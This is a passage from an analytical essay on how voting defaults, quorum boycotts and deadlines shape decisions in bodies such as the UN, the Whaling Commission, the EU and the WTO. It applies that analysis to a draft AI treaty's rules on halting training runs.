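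After a Soviet veto stalled the question in the Security Council on 30 November 1950, the General Assembly found on 1 February 1951 that Beijing had engaged in aggression in Korea, by 44 votes to 7 with nine abstentions. The Assembly also acted in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt. Its first emergency special session created a UN force, which could enter Egypt only with Egypt's consent.

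Permanent members of the Council cannot veto procedural decisions, as two votes on Ukraine in February 2022 showed. On 25 February, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began, 11 members voted for a draft resolution condemning it, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Two days later, each member voted as it had before on resolution 2623, which called an emergency special session of the General Assembly. The resolution passed because the question was procedural.

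The session opened on 28 February. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not. The Assembly has reconvened the session several times since, with varying majorities. In February 2025, 93 states voted for a resolution calling for Russian withdrawal and 18, including the United States, voted against it.

The Assembly's recommendations have had some practical effect where governments chose to act on them. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage caused by the war in Ukraine, and a group of mostly European governments set one up the following year. But if a divided council referred a halt finding to a body with the Assembly's powers, that body could declare that a model had crossed the threshold but could not oblige any state to stop the training.

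## Quorum rules and how a boycott uses them

The Soviet Union's boycott in 1950 could not stop the Security Council from acting because the Council needs only a certain number of votes in favour. Many other bodies also require a minimum number of members to be present, so a minority that would lose a vote can sometimes block the proposal by leaving.

An attendance quorum is the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid, while an approval quorum is the number who must vote in favour. The UN General Assembly has an attendance quorum of 97 members, and the Security Council's requirement of nine votes in favour works as an approval quorum.

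Attendance quorums exist to keep a small group from deciding for everyone. The International Astronomical Union had none in 2006, when it decided that Pluto was no longer a planet. It voted at the end of its meeting, after most participants had left, and fewer than 500 of roughly 10,000 members took part. The decision drew strong protests but still stands.

### When leaving works better than voting

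Suppose a council has 51 members and an attendance quorum of 26, and decides by a simple majority of those voting. Twenty-four members support a proposal, 20 oppose it, and seven are absent. If the opponents stay, 44 members are present and the proposal passes by 24 votes to 20. If they leave, the 24 supporters are two short of a quorum and the council cannot vote.

Opponents of a decision gain by leaving when the supporters present outnumber them but cannot fill the quorum without them. Members who stay and abstain count toward the quorum, so the supporters and abstainers together must number fewer than the quorum requires.

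The boycott fails if any two of the 20 opponents stay in their seats, because the quorum of 26 is then met and the proposal passes by 24 votes to 2. It also fails if any two of the seven members who were already absent turn up, however those two vote.

An approval quorum takes away the reason to leave, because a walkout by opponents does not reduce the number of votes in favour:

| Rule, in addition to a simple majority | Opponents stay | Opponents leave |
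|---|---|---|
| 26 members present | Passes, 24 to 20 | No valid vote |
| 20 votes in favour | Passes, 24 to 20 | Passes, 24 to 0 |
| 26 votes in favour | Fails, two votes short | Fails, two votes short |

In the last row the opponents win, but they would win from their seats too.

Who gains from a boycott also depends on the default outcome. Under a reversed vote, a finding stands unless members vote to reject it, so its supporters may want to leave. If 24 members of this council wanted to reject a finding and 20 wanted to keep it, the 20 could save it by leaving and breaking the quorum.

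### Lower turnout in referendums

Researchers have studied this incentive mostly in referendums, where the quorum is a share of the electorate. International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid* shows that Italy's constitution requires a majority of eligible voters to take part. In June 2025, five referendums on labour law and citizenship failed because only about 30% of voters took part. Governing parties had encouraged people to stay away, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to her polling station but did not take a ballot.

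A quorum meant to raise turnout can therefore lower it. If 35 of 100 voters favour a reform and 25 oppose it, turnout could reach 60 without a quorum, because both sides have a reason to vote. But a quorum of 50 lets the opponents defeat the reform by staying home, since turnout then falls to 35. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, called this the "quorum paradox". In their model, expected turnout can exceed the quorum level only when there is no quorum.

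They advised setting the quorum below half the hoped-for turnout. In the example, someone who wants 60 people to vote would set it below 30. The 35 supporters could then meet the quorum by themselves, so the opponents would have to vote.

Evidence from real referendums supports this. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) examined every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the EU, and found that abstention was more than ten percentage points higher with a participation quorum. This comparison alone can't show that the quorum was the cause, because countries that choose such quorums may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout. A laboratory experiment by Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) strengthens the case that quorums reduce turnout. Participation fell under both kinds of quorum,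 and boycotts by supporters of the status quo became much more likely.

The effect in the laboratory was smaller with an approval quorum, but it did not disappear. One probable reason is that opponents who expect the other side to miss the quorum do not need to vote.

Theorists disagree about how much better approval quorums are than participation quorums. Maniquet and Morelli (2015), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, found that a participation quorum can keep the status quo when the reform would be better, or let through a reform that should fail. An approval quorum avoided both errors in their model. In an earlier version of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi treated the two rules as the same in practice because both led to the same behaviour. They modelled parties deciding how hard to mobilise their voters, while Maniquet and Morelli concentrated on uncertainty about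 the size of the electorate. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, compared equally strict versions of the two rules and still found outcomes in which supporters of the status quo abstain strategically.

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) used a different model in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* to show that a quorum does not always protect the status quo. This could happen, for example, if only some opponents join a boycott. Suppose the council of 51 has 23 supporters and 24 opponents present. The opponents would win a vote, but four of them leave because they expect the rest to follow. The others stay, which leaves 43 members present, enough for a quorum, and the proposal passes by 23 votes to 20.

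Only part of this research applies to states. Many citizens skip a referendum because voting takes effort, and nobody knows for certain what the others think. Delegations have already travelled to the meeting and usually know one another's positions, so a quorum is unlikely to make them less diligent in general. But knowing those positions also lets opponents work out exactly how many of them must leave to break the quorum, which no Italian party can do. The approval quorum also looks better for states than it did in the laboratory, since voting takes almost no effort for a delegate who is already in the room.

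Unlike a voter who stays home, a state that boycotts a meeting is visibly absent and loses its say on whatever else comes up in that session. This may be why deliberate quorum-breaking seems to be rare in international bodies. The clearest exception is the International Whaling Commission (IWC).

### The whale sanctuary that never came to a vote

The IWC regulates whaling through a binding set of rules called the Schedule. Changing it takes three quarters of the votes cast for and against, and lifting the commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling would take the same majority. South American governments have tried for more than two decades to add a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Governments that favour whaling object that the plan has no scientific basis and treats every whale species alike.

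Under the commission's rules, "attendance by a majority of the members" makes a quorum. In 2011, when the commission had 89 members, 21 of them left before a vote on the sanctuary. Only 37 remained, and the chair ruled that there was no quorum. Members then discussed the rule for a year and left it unchanged.

They faced the same problem at Portorož in Slovenia in October 2022. According to the Australian Marine Conservation Society, the opponents first asked for an assurance that the sanctuary would not come to a vote, and did not get one. Simmonds, in *Outrage at the meeting of the International Whaling Commission*, recalled that as the session began, the Caribbean and African delegations' seats were empty and Iceland's delegation was leaving. Sixteen members stayed away by one count and 17 by another. That left 42 of the commission's 88 members in the room, three short of a quorum. The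 IWC confirms that the absences prevented the vote.

At least one likely supporter, South Africa, was missing for other reasons. It had not come to the plenary at all, which Daily Maverick's *South Africa conspicuous by its absence from International Whaling Commission meeting* called a surprise to many. Its presence alone would not have been enough, but with two more governments the supporters could have gone ahead.

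The members still in the room argued about what "attendance" meant. Supporters of the sanctuary said it meant attendance at the meeting as a whole, where the absent delegations were still registered. Their opponents said it meant being in the room for the vote. The United States opposes commercial whaling but agreed with the opponents on this point, because it did not think a minority should take such a decision. The chair also agreed with them. This reading fits the purpose of a quorum better, since a delegation outside the room does nothing to make a decision more representative.

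The opponents may not have had to leave to win. The Chilean campaign group Centro de Conservación Cetacea says in *Twisted rules whalers gain* (2024) that support for the sanctuary had reached the 75% threshold in both 2011 and 2022. This is doubtful for 2011, because if the 37 governments that stayed had voted for the sanctuary and the 21 that left had voted against, it would have had 64%. When the proposal came to a vote in 2012, it also received 64%, with 38 votes for and 21 against.

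The claim is more plausible for 2022. A vote of 42 to 16 would have been 72%, just short of the required three-quarters. But some governments had lost their votes because they owed the commission money. *Whales in the red n°3*, by the French environmental group Robin des Bois, reported that on the eve of the decision 52 of the countries present could vote, six fewer than the 58 that stayed or left. If at least three of those six were among the absentees, and everyone else voted as expected, the sanctuary would have passed. The count was close enough that leaving was safer for the opponents than voting.

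### A ruling in place of a new rule

The commission put the quorum first on the agenda of its next meeting, in Lima in September 2024. A working group offered three ways to change the rules, but members agreed on none, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The commission could have changed its rules of procedure by simple majority, but it sought consensus, which allowed the governments that had benefited from the unclear rule to keep it.

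The acting chair, Nick Gales of Australia, then settled the matter for that meeting by interpreting the existing rule. He would count members at the start of each 90-minute session, and a quorum at that point would hold until the session ended. He also promised to announce in advance the sessions in which members would make decisions, as the IWC's *CO2412 Recommendation 2024 by Consensus* (2024) records.

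This time the commission voted, with 40 votes for the sanctuary, 14 against and three abstentions, according to World Animal News' *Denied Protection Again*. The 40 votes in favor were 74% of those cast for or against. The sanctuary would have been adopted if one opponent had abstained.

Gales's ruling was probably only part of the reason the opponents stayed in the room. It stops a walkout during a session, but in 2022 many delegations were missing from the start. Attendance may have mattered more. Centro de Conservación Cetacea wrote that supporters had tried to bring enough friendly governments to Lima to fill the quorum without the others. Of the 68 governments that attended, about 24 would have had to stay away to break the quorum, and only 14 voted no. The opponents also had just enough votes to win, so they didn't need a boycott.

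The commission asked the working group to bring two options to its 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that the sanctuary again fell short of the majority it needed at that meeting. In its summary of the texts that delegates approved, Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) lists resolutions on stranded whales and ship strikes but no new quorum rule. It also reports that all 89 member governments attended, so 45 would have had to leave to break the quorum. A group of that size could have defeated the sanctuary by voting against it.

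Members can also boycott votes held between meetings. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) may hold these by post or email, and the result is valid only if a majority of members vote. A government that expects to lose can therefore try to invalidate the vote by not replying.

### France's empty chair, 1965 and 1966

On 1 July 1965 the six members of the European Economic Community failed to agree on how to pay for their common farm policy. France recalled its ambassador to the Community, and its ministers stopped attending the Council, where the six governments took their decisions. President Charles de Gaulle objected to the European Commission's plan to combine farm funding with more power for the Commission and the European Parliament. He also wanted to block the extension of majority voting to more subjects, which the treaty scheduled for 1 January 1966.

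The Council could still make some decisions without France. Where the treaty already allowed a qualified majority, a proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the Council's 17 weighted votes. France had four and the other five governments had 13, so they could pass such a proposal even without Luxembourg's single vote. Where the treaty required unanimity, France could block a decision by staying away.

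The five met without France but mostly refrained from using the votes they had. They wanted France to come back, and new farm rules would have been worth little if France, the Community's largest agricultural producer, refused to apply them. France also disputed whether the Council could lawfully decide without it. Routine business continued in writing, and France still answered some of the written requests. In October 1965 the five publicly reaffirmed the treaty and invited France to a meeting of ministers without the Commission.

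The boycott also hurt France, whose farmers stood to gain most from the funding that the crisis held up. Farm leaders turned against de Gaulle, who unexpectedly needed a second round to win the presidential election that December.

The six governments ended the crisis in Luxembourg in late January 1966. They agreed that when a majority decision touched a country's very important interests, they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to all. France added that the discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. The others did not accept this. The text records that the six disagreed about what should happen if they found no such solution, and it sets no default outcome.

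In practice France got much of what it wanted. Majority voting formally expanded in 1966, but governments seldom used it on contested matters until the 1980s. In May 1982 other governments outvoted Britain on farm prices, even though Britain had invoked the Luxembourg text. That text had protected France for 16 years because its partners believed it might boycott meetings again, but it did not protect Britain once most of the other governments were ready to vote.

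In 1950, the Security Council had gone ahead without the Soviet Union. The voting rules explain only part of the difference, since France's five partners could also have gone ahead without it on some matters. The Security Council's majority was acting against a Soviet ally and did not need Soviet help, whereas the five could not run a common market without France.

### An appeals court without judges

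A government can also defeat a quorum by keeping seats empty. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members must hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by consensus, so any government can block an appointment.

The United States refused to reappoint one Appellate Body member in 2016 and has blocked all new appointments since 2017. It complained that the body exceeded its powers, missed its 90-day deadline for rulings and treated its own past decisions as binding precedent. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism but did not think it justified closing the court. Members' terms expired one by one until, on 10 December 2019, two of the last three left. The remaining member could not hear an appeal alone, and her term ended in November 2020.

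The collapse combined two default outcomes: a seat stays empty if governments can't agree on a new member, and a panel's report has to wait while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore suspend a report indefinitely by appealing to the empty court, a move trade lawyers call an appeal into the void.

In December 2022, days after a panel had upheld the European Union's complaint about Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, Indonesia appealed to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The United States did the same in January 2023 with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States had done the most to leave the Appellate Body without members, but it was one of many countries that benefited.

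The Appellate Body still had no members in 2026. Since April 2020, a group of governments including the European Union, China, Canada and Brazil has used a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on a WTO rule that lets the two sides of a dispute choose arbitration. They promise in advance not to appeal to the Appellate Body, and three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear any appeal instead. The arbitrators' award binds both sides without a vote in the Dispute Settlement Body, so nobody can block it there.

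By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members. Its arbitrators had issued two awards by the end of July 2025, one in December 2022 on Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe and one that July on Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The small number of awards may not mean the arrangement has failed, since a government that cannot block a panel's report by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body has more reason to settle or accept the report. The main weakness is limited membership. The United States, India and Indonesia had not joined, so the arrangement does not help a government that wins a case against one of them.

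### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to count members who leave as still present. Gales did this for each session in Lima, and an earlier draft amendment to the IWC's rules would have had the chair announce a quorum just before each vote, after which departures would not affect it. Under such a rule, if the opponents in the council of 51 walked out, the proposal would still pass by 24 votes to none. The rule does not cover members who never attend the session. Announcing the time of a vote protects delegations from a surprise vote, but it also lets opponents know which session to miss. Counting departed members as present also allows the rest to decide without delegations that left because of an emergency at home.

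Companies and associations often lower the quorum when a first meeting fails. If the council of 51 met again a week later with a quorum of 17, the 24 supporters could go ahead, and the opponents would have a reason to return and argue. Herrera and Mattozzi's advice can guide how low to set the quorum. If 44 members normally attend and none abstain, the winning side in a vote has at least 23, so opponents cannot break a quorum of 22 by staying away. However, a lower quorum lets fewer members decide for everyone, which is what the quorum was supposed to prevent. The second meeting also delays the decision, and if the vote is on a halt finding, training could continue during the extra week.

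With an approval quorum, the body no longer has to check attendance, but every absent member makes a proposal harder to pass. This disadvantages governments that support a proposal but cannot afford to send anyone. A high threshold can also block proposals with wide support. If the whaling commission had required 45 votes in favour, a majority of its members, the sanctuary's 40 votes in Lima would have been too few even without the three-quarters rule. A lower threshold, such as 20 votes in the council of 51, still prevents a handful of members from deciding for the whole body.

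None of these rules helps when seats are empty, but a treaty can prevent vacancies by keeping members in office until they are replaced. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay on until their places are filled, and finish the cases they have begun. The Appellate Body had only a weaker rule, which it wrote itself, letting departing members complete appeals already assigned to them. Three of them used it to finish a case about Australia's plain tobacco packaging in June 2020. The United States had objected to the rule because it thought only the WTO's governments could extend a member's term.

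If the WTO's treaty had contained the Court's rule, blocking appointments would not have closed the Appellate Body in 2019. But the rule might have created the opposite problem, because a government that likes the sitting members can keep them there by rejecting every successor. Members who know this may also try to please the government protecting them. A limit on how long they may stay would reduce that risk. So would letting someone else appoint a successor if governments have not agreed on one after a few months, as the WTO's director-general can already do for panels.

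## How the default shapes bargaining and delay

Negotiators compare each offer with what will happen if the talks fail, so this default outcome can change a decision without ever taking effect. A government that would suffer from failure accepts terms it would otherwise refuse, while one that likes the default can hold out for more.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built a simple model of how the default shapes bargaining. They had in mind American communities where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the community spends an amount fixed by law. The official knows what the voters want and seeks the largest budget that will pass. Nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot.

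### What a proposer can obtain

The same reasoning applies to a council that has to choose how strictly to limit AI training, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a full halt). Suppose one member's vote decides the outcome. This member prefers 4 and judges other levels only by their distance from 4, so 2 and 6 are equally bad. It accepts any proposal that is at least as close to 4 as the default is.

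The deciding member prefers 4 and will accept any proposal at least as close to 4 as the default, which is the outcome if members fail to agree. If the default is 0, the member will accept anything from 0 to 8, so a proposer who wants strict limits can obtain 8. If the default is 7, the member will accept only 1 to 7, so a proposer who wants no limits can obtain 1.

| Default outcome | What the deciding member accepts | Result if the proposer wants 10 | Result if the proposer wants 0 |
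|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | Only 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |

A severe default can thus produce a mild agreement. Suppose failure means a full halt (10). If members who oppose all restrictions control what is proposed, they can propose no restrictions (0) and win, because the deciding member dislikes a full halt even more. If supporters of a halt have that control, they can offer nothing, let the talks fail and get the halt.

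The further the default is from what the deciding member wants, the more power the proposer has over the outcome. If the default is 4, the deciding member's preferred outcome, the proposer has no power. The proposer also has none if others can freely amend the text, because someone can move an amendment to 4. Romer and Rosenthal expected the default to make no difference in that case.

Under consensus, any member can block a proposal. Suppose three members prefer 1, 4 and 9. If failure to agree leaves the outcome at 0, the member that prefers 1 accepts nothing above 2, so a strict proposer gets 2 instead of the 8 that a majority would accept. If failure leaves it at 7, the member that prefers 9 refuses anything lower and the member that prefers 4 refuses anything higher. The outcome is then stuck at 7, much as the European Community was stuck with its farm prices.

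### School budgets and the threat of zero

Oregon's school districts could spend up to a set limit each year without voter approval. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. In many districts it was zero.

Suppose the deciding voter in one district wants to spend $4 million. If rejection means a budget of zero, the school board can win approval for $8 million. If the board may spend $3 million without a vote, the voter will refuse anything above $5 million. Voters may therefore do better when the board can spend some money without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts where the board could spend more without a vote would spend less overall, other things being equal, but in 1978 they were still working on a test of this prediction.

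They were also wary of a bill then before the US Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. Its sponsors wanted to end outdated programmes. But if most members of Congress would hate to see a programme end, the threat of a zero budget helps the agency that asks for the money.

When nearly everyone wants to renew an international mandate, whoever drafts the renewal has a similar advantage. The UN expert panels on North Korea and Iran were different because a government with a veto was content to see them end.

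### A new default for the EU budget

International bodies seldom change only the default, so its effect is hard to measure. The EU's annual budget offers some evidence, although the Lisbon Treaty changed other steps in the procedure along with the default.

The European Parliament usually wants to spend more than the governments in the Council. Until the 2010 budget, it could raise part of the spending above the level the Council wanted. Now the two must agree on the whole budget. If they fail, the EU runs on monthly budgets based on the previous year's spending or the Commission's proposal, whichever is lower. The Council can increase these monthly sums, but the Parliament can only freeze them.

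In *Power, money and reversion points*, Benedetto compared the budgets from 2007 to 2016 and interviewed officials who had negotiated them. Before the change, agreed payments were 0.77% to 2% higher than the Council requested. In 2011 and 2012 they matched its request exactly. The Parliament also began asking for less, which narrowed the gap between its opening position and the Council's.

Talks broke down over the budgets for 2011, 2013 and 2015, the first such failures since 1987. For 2011, the Parliament had accepted the Council's spending figures but held out for a say in the EU's future revenue and long-term spending. It ended up with a budget on the Council's terms and a written promise of involvement in the long-term talks. One official described the Parliament's habit of opening high and giving in as an "out-of-date, out-of-touch tactic". After each breakdown, the two sides agreed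 on a new draft within weeks, so the monthly budgets never took effect.

In 2013 the default favoured the Parliament. Governments wanted a smaller spending plan for 2014 to 2020, with payments limited to 0.95% of the EU's gross national income instead of 1%. Without an agreement, the old, higher limits would have carried over. The Parliament made its approval conditional on extra payments for 2013 and 2014, and largely got them. Agreed payments for 2014 were 0.42% below what it had asked for, compared with a gap of more than 3% in 2011.

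This reversal is stronger evidence than the comparison before and after Lisbon. By Benedetto's count, agreed payments were already closer to the Council's position than to the Parliament's in every year from 2007 to 2010. The debt crisis also gave governments reasons to economise. Later amendments to the budgets then brought final payments for 2012 and 2013 closer to the Parliament's position than to the Council's.

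Crombez and Høyland (2015) read the new procedure differently. They thought it put the two institutions on an equal footing, but found that, given what the members of both wanted, the Parliament gained no power from its right to reject a budget. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a right to reject is worth little to anyone who would dislike the result of using it.

### Clauses that governments leave alone

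A default can also last because governments do nothing to change it. Many treaties let each member choose whether the International Court of Justice may hear disputes about the treaty. Some of these treaties require a declaration to accept the Court's jurisdiction, while others require one to refuse it.

Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) compared how states used clauses on the Court's jurisdiction. According to Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, 80% of states kept the Court's jurisdiction when they could opt out, but only a small percentage accepted it when they had to opt in. When Hyvarinen wrote, only the Netherlands had opted in under the UN climate convention.

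Making a declaration takes a government almost no effort, so negotiators who weighed only their interests should have ended up with similar results under opt-in and opt-out clauses. Galbraith concluded that governments, like individuals, tend to stay with the option a text presents as normal. Treaties with opt-out clauses may also have covered subjects on which states were more willing to accept a court, though Hyvarinen reported that such factors did not seem to explain the difference.

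This kind of inertia probably matters more when states tacitly accept technical amendments than in a dispute that ministers follow closely. In such a dispute, governments that leave a default alone are more likely to do so because it suits them.

### Who can afford to wait

The side that likes the default can stall without losing anything. But a rule may set one default while members are still negotiating and another once the deadline passes, and a government may like only one of them.

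Suppose AI training may continue without limits during the talks. If there is no deadline, a government that wants no limits only has to keep talking. If limits of 7 take effect after 30 days, the government still gains by waiting, but it must make an acceptable offer before the deadline. Its best plan is to stall for 29 days and then propose limits of 1. If the council instead suspends training during the talks, supporters of strict limits have a reason to stall.

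Requesting more data is a convenient way to delay a decision, because outsiders can't easily tell an honest question from a stalling tactic. Members can also raise procedural objections, as with the motion that postponed the shipping emissions rules for a year. Or they can withhold agreement on a chair, as China and Russia did with the Security Council's Iran committee.

These tactics are riskier when a time limit keeps running while members argue. The UN Ombudsperson has limited time to gather information, so a government cannot keep a sanctions case open by asking more questions. On the Iran committee, by contrast, members had no deadline for choosing a chair, and the dispute lasted for months.

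A deadline can also reward stalling. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, states friendly to the accused can prevent an inspection by dragging out the debate until the four days allowed for approving it have passed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, delay helps the government that requested the inspection.

Governments may also bring more complaints when the accused cannot stall them. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) describes how the WTO gave its members an automatic right to bring trade complaints. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) counted 207 cases under the old GATT system from 1948 to 1989. Governments brought 185 complaints in the WTO's first five years, according to *The WTO Dispute Settlement System*.

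Not all of that increase came from the end of obstruction, because the WTO also had more members and its rules covered subjects, such as services and patents, that the old system had left out. Still, the numbers fit the idea that a complaint is more useful once the accused cannot obstruct it.

### Agreements in the last seconds

If negotiators lose little by waiting until the deadline, agreements should come late. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found this pattern in 1988 when they compared several laboratory experiments. Anonymous pairs bargained by computer over how to divide lottery tickets for a cash prize. If they didn't agree within a fixed number of minutes, neither got anything. The terms differed considerably between experiments, but in every experiment many pairs settled only in the final seconds. In one sample of lawsuits, 70% also settled in the last 30 days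 before the trial and 13% on the day itself.

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 varied the deadline for bargaining. The 360 students took a general knowledge quiz and then bargained in pairs over a salary budget. Their instructions mentioned that the better performer had received two thirds in the past, so that student could argue for two thirds and the other for half. A pair that ran out of time got nothing from the bargaining.

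| | Ten minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4 (4.5%) | 22 (31.4%) |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreements reached in the last five seconds | 26 of 85 (31%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |
| Better performer's average share | 59% | 60% |

With 45 seconds, the failure rate rose to 38%. The students who had 90 seconds still had time to exchange several proposals. They started about as far apart as the others, and those who reached agreement made similar concessions. The shorter deadline therefore hardly changed the terms of agreements, but it made failure about seven times as common. Last-second deals rose from 29% to 34% of all pairs, including those that failed, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

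Most earlier experiments had found instead that people conceded more under time pressure. The Turkish result may depend on the two competing ideas of a fair share, which gave both students a reason to hold firm. Governments often have competing precedents too. But laboratory experiments lasting a few minutes can't show how many days a council needs, and failure in these experiments hurt both sides. In a council, the default usually suits someone, who may not want a deal even at the last second. The 30 days before UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 ended without a deal.

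*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) attributes late agreements to reputation. Some negotiators are too stubborn to compromise, and others gain by imitating them for as long as they can. If nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, negotiators may hold out too long and lose a deal both sides wanted. Hungary's last-minute agreement to renew the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2025 fits this explanation, since the other governments could not be sure Hungary would give way.

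The side under more time pressure is at a disadvantage if it reveals that pressure. In theory, if each side has a secret deadline, both should wait until the earlier deadline, when the side facing it concedes everything. Making an offer sooner would only reveal weakness. A government that needs a result before an election therefore has good reason to hide how much the date matters.

Delay can also be useful. In *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) modelled two parties who both lose by waiting and found that this loss can make them more open about what they know, which leads to better decisions. A deadline can interrupt that process by leading the parties to stop making concessions, either until just before the end or for good.

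An extension helps if the parties have stopped conceding for good, but if they are only waiting for the final moment, it makes them wait longer and leaves them worse off. A chair deciding whether to extend the talks can't easily tell which is happening, since nobody is conceding in either case. Damiano and colleagues found that a deadline works best when the initial disagreement is moderate.

A council that shortens its deadline to prevent stalling should therefore expect to use its default more often. Shortening the deadline is reasonable only if the members can accept the default.

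### Where governments depart from the model

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote in which the proposer knows exactly what everyone wants. If the proposer is even slightly wrong about this, the proposal can fail. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the proposal fails, and the proposer believes that the deciding member prefers 5 when it really prefers 4. The proposer asks for 10, which is six steps stricter than the member wants. The member chooses 0 instead, which is four steps milder than it wants. A careful proposer would ask for less than 8 to be safe.

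Most councils can also vote again after a proposal fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to uncertain turnout and to a series of votes. A proposer who can return after a defeat risks less by trying a high figure first, but voters also risk less by rejecting it, because they may get a better offer next time.

Governments also care about their reputation and future dealings. The deciding member loses nothing by accepting 8 when failure means 0, but it might refuse to deter similar proposals. People turn down money in laboratory experiments too. In one game, a player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players refused about 20% of offers when they had plenty of time and about 60% under time pressure, though the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly.

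A default also has little force if members expect others to ignore it, as nearly all governments ignored the American attempt at snapback in 2020. Suppose a treaty requires a full halt (10) if the council fails to agree, but members expect so many states to disregard it that the real effect will be closer to 3. The deciding member then accepts only proposals between 3 and 5. Opponents of restrictions can no longer use the fear of a full halt to obtain 0, and supporters can't get more than 5.

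Members may also leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that withdrawal clauses are pervasive in treaties. Suppose a state that hosts a leading AI developer would withdraw rather than accept limits above 5. If the default is 0, a strict proposer that wants to keep this state in the treaty has to stop at 5, although the deciding member would accept 8. With a default of 7, the state would leave if the talks failed. If its developers then kept training without limits, governments that wanted strict limits would also have reason to fear the default, and might accept an offer well below 7.

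## What AI halt proposals and rules do when no decision is reached

Draft AI treaties set different defaults for different stages of the negotiation. In the most detailed one, by Scher and colleagues, training stops if governments disagree at one step but continues if they disagree at the next.

### A council of two

The draft measures training by the number of floating-point operations, or calculations, used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allows those below 10²² without permission. Developers need approval for each run between these limits, and inspectors monitor it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it.

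An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes new decisions by consensus, so a proposed change fails if the two disagree. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work, and either council member can veto that body's decisions.

| Question | If the United States and China disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May a monitored run start? | One country's inspector does not sign | No training |
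| Should a run under way pause? | One member vetoes the pause | Training continues |
| Should an emergency limit last beyond 30 days? | One member refuses | The old limit returns |
| Should the council inspect a suspected site? | No consensus | No inspection |
| Has a state broken the agreement? | No consensus | No finding, but states may act alone |

Before a monitored run starts, inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing at the training facility. Either can refuse or demand changes. They have no deadline, so never answering blocks the run just as refusing does.

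Once training begins, the default reverses. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. This is the draft's closest equivalent to a halt finding. The body needs nobody's approval to order the pause, but the government whose company is training the model can veto it if that government sits on the council. The other country's inspector has already signed by then, and the draft has no clause for withdrawing a signature.

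The Director-General can also immediately tighten the limits on training, unmonitored groups of chips and research if waiting would create a security risk. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. It is unclear whether a member can veto them sooner. The general veto has no exception for emergencies, but the 30-day period would serve little purpose if one government could cancel a change on the first day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, writes in its *Summary* (2026) that emergency updates can last up to 30 days before they need the council's approval.

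Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit above which runs are banned from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, and the United States wants to keep the new limit but China does not. On day 31 the old limit returns. Every run between the two limits would still need an American inspector's signature, so the United States could keep refusing them one by one, in China as well as at home. It could not do this if the emergency change concerned chips. The draft lets people keep groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. If the Director-General reduced that to eight and the change lapsed, owners could again keep groups of up to 16 unmonitored without anyone's signature.

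Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits and against overzealous officials who might impose misguided ones. However, a fixed limit can become weaker over time. The authors cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft's restrictions on the research behind such improvements should slow them, but the authors expect that some progress may be impossible to stop. A government that wants more capable models could therefore gain by blocking every update to the limit.

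The council must also agree on a Director-General every four years, and the draft names nobody to serve if the council cannot agree. A vacancy would leave no one to make emergency changes, much as the WTO's empty Appellate Body left no one to hear appeals.

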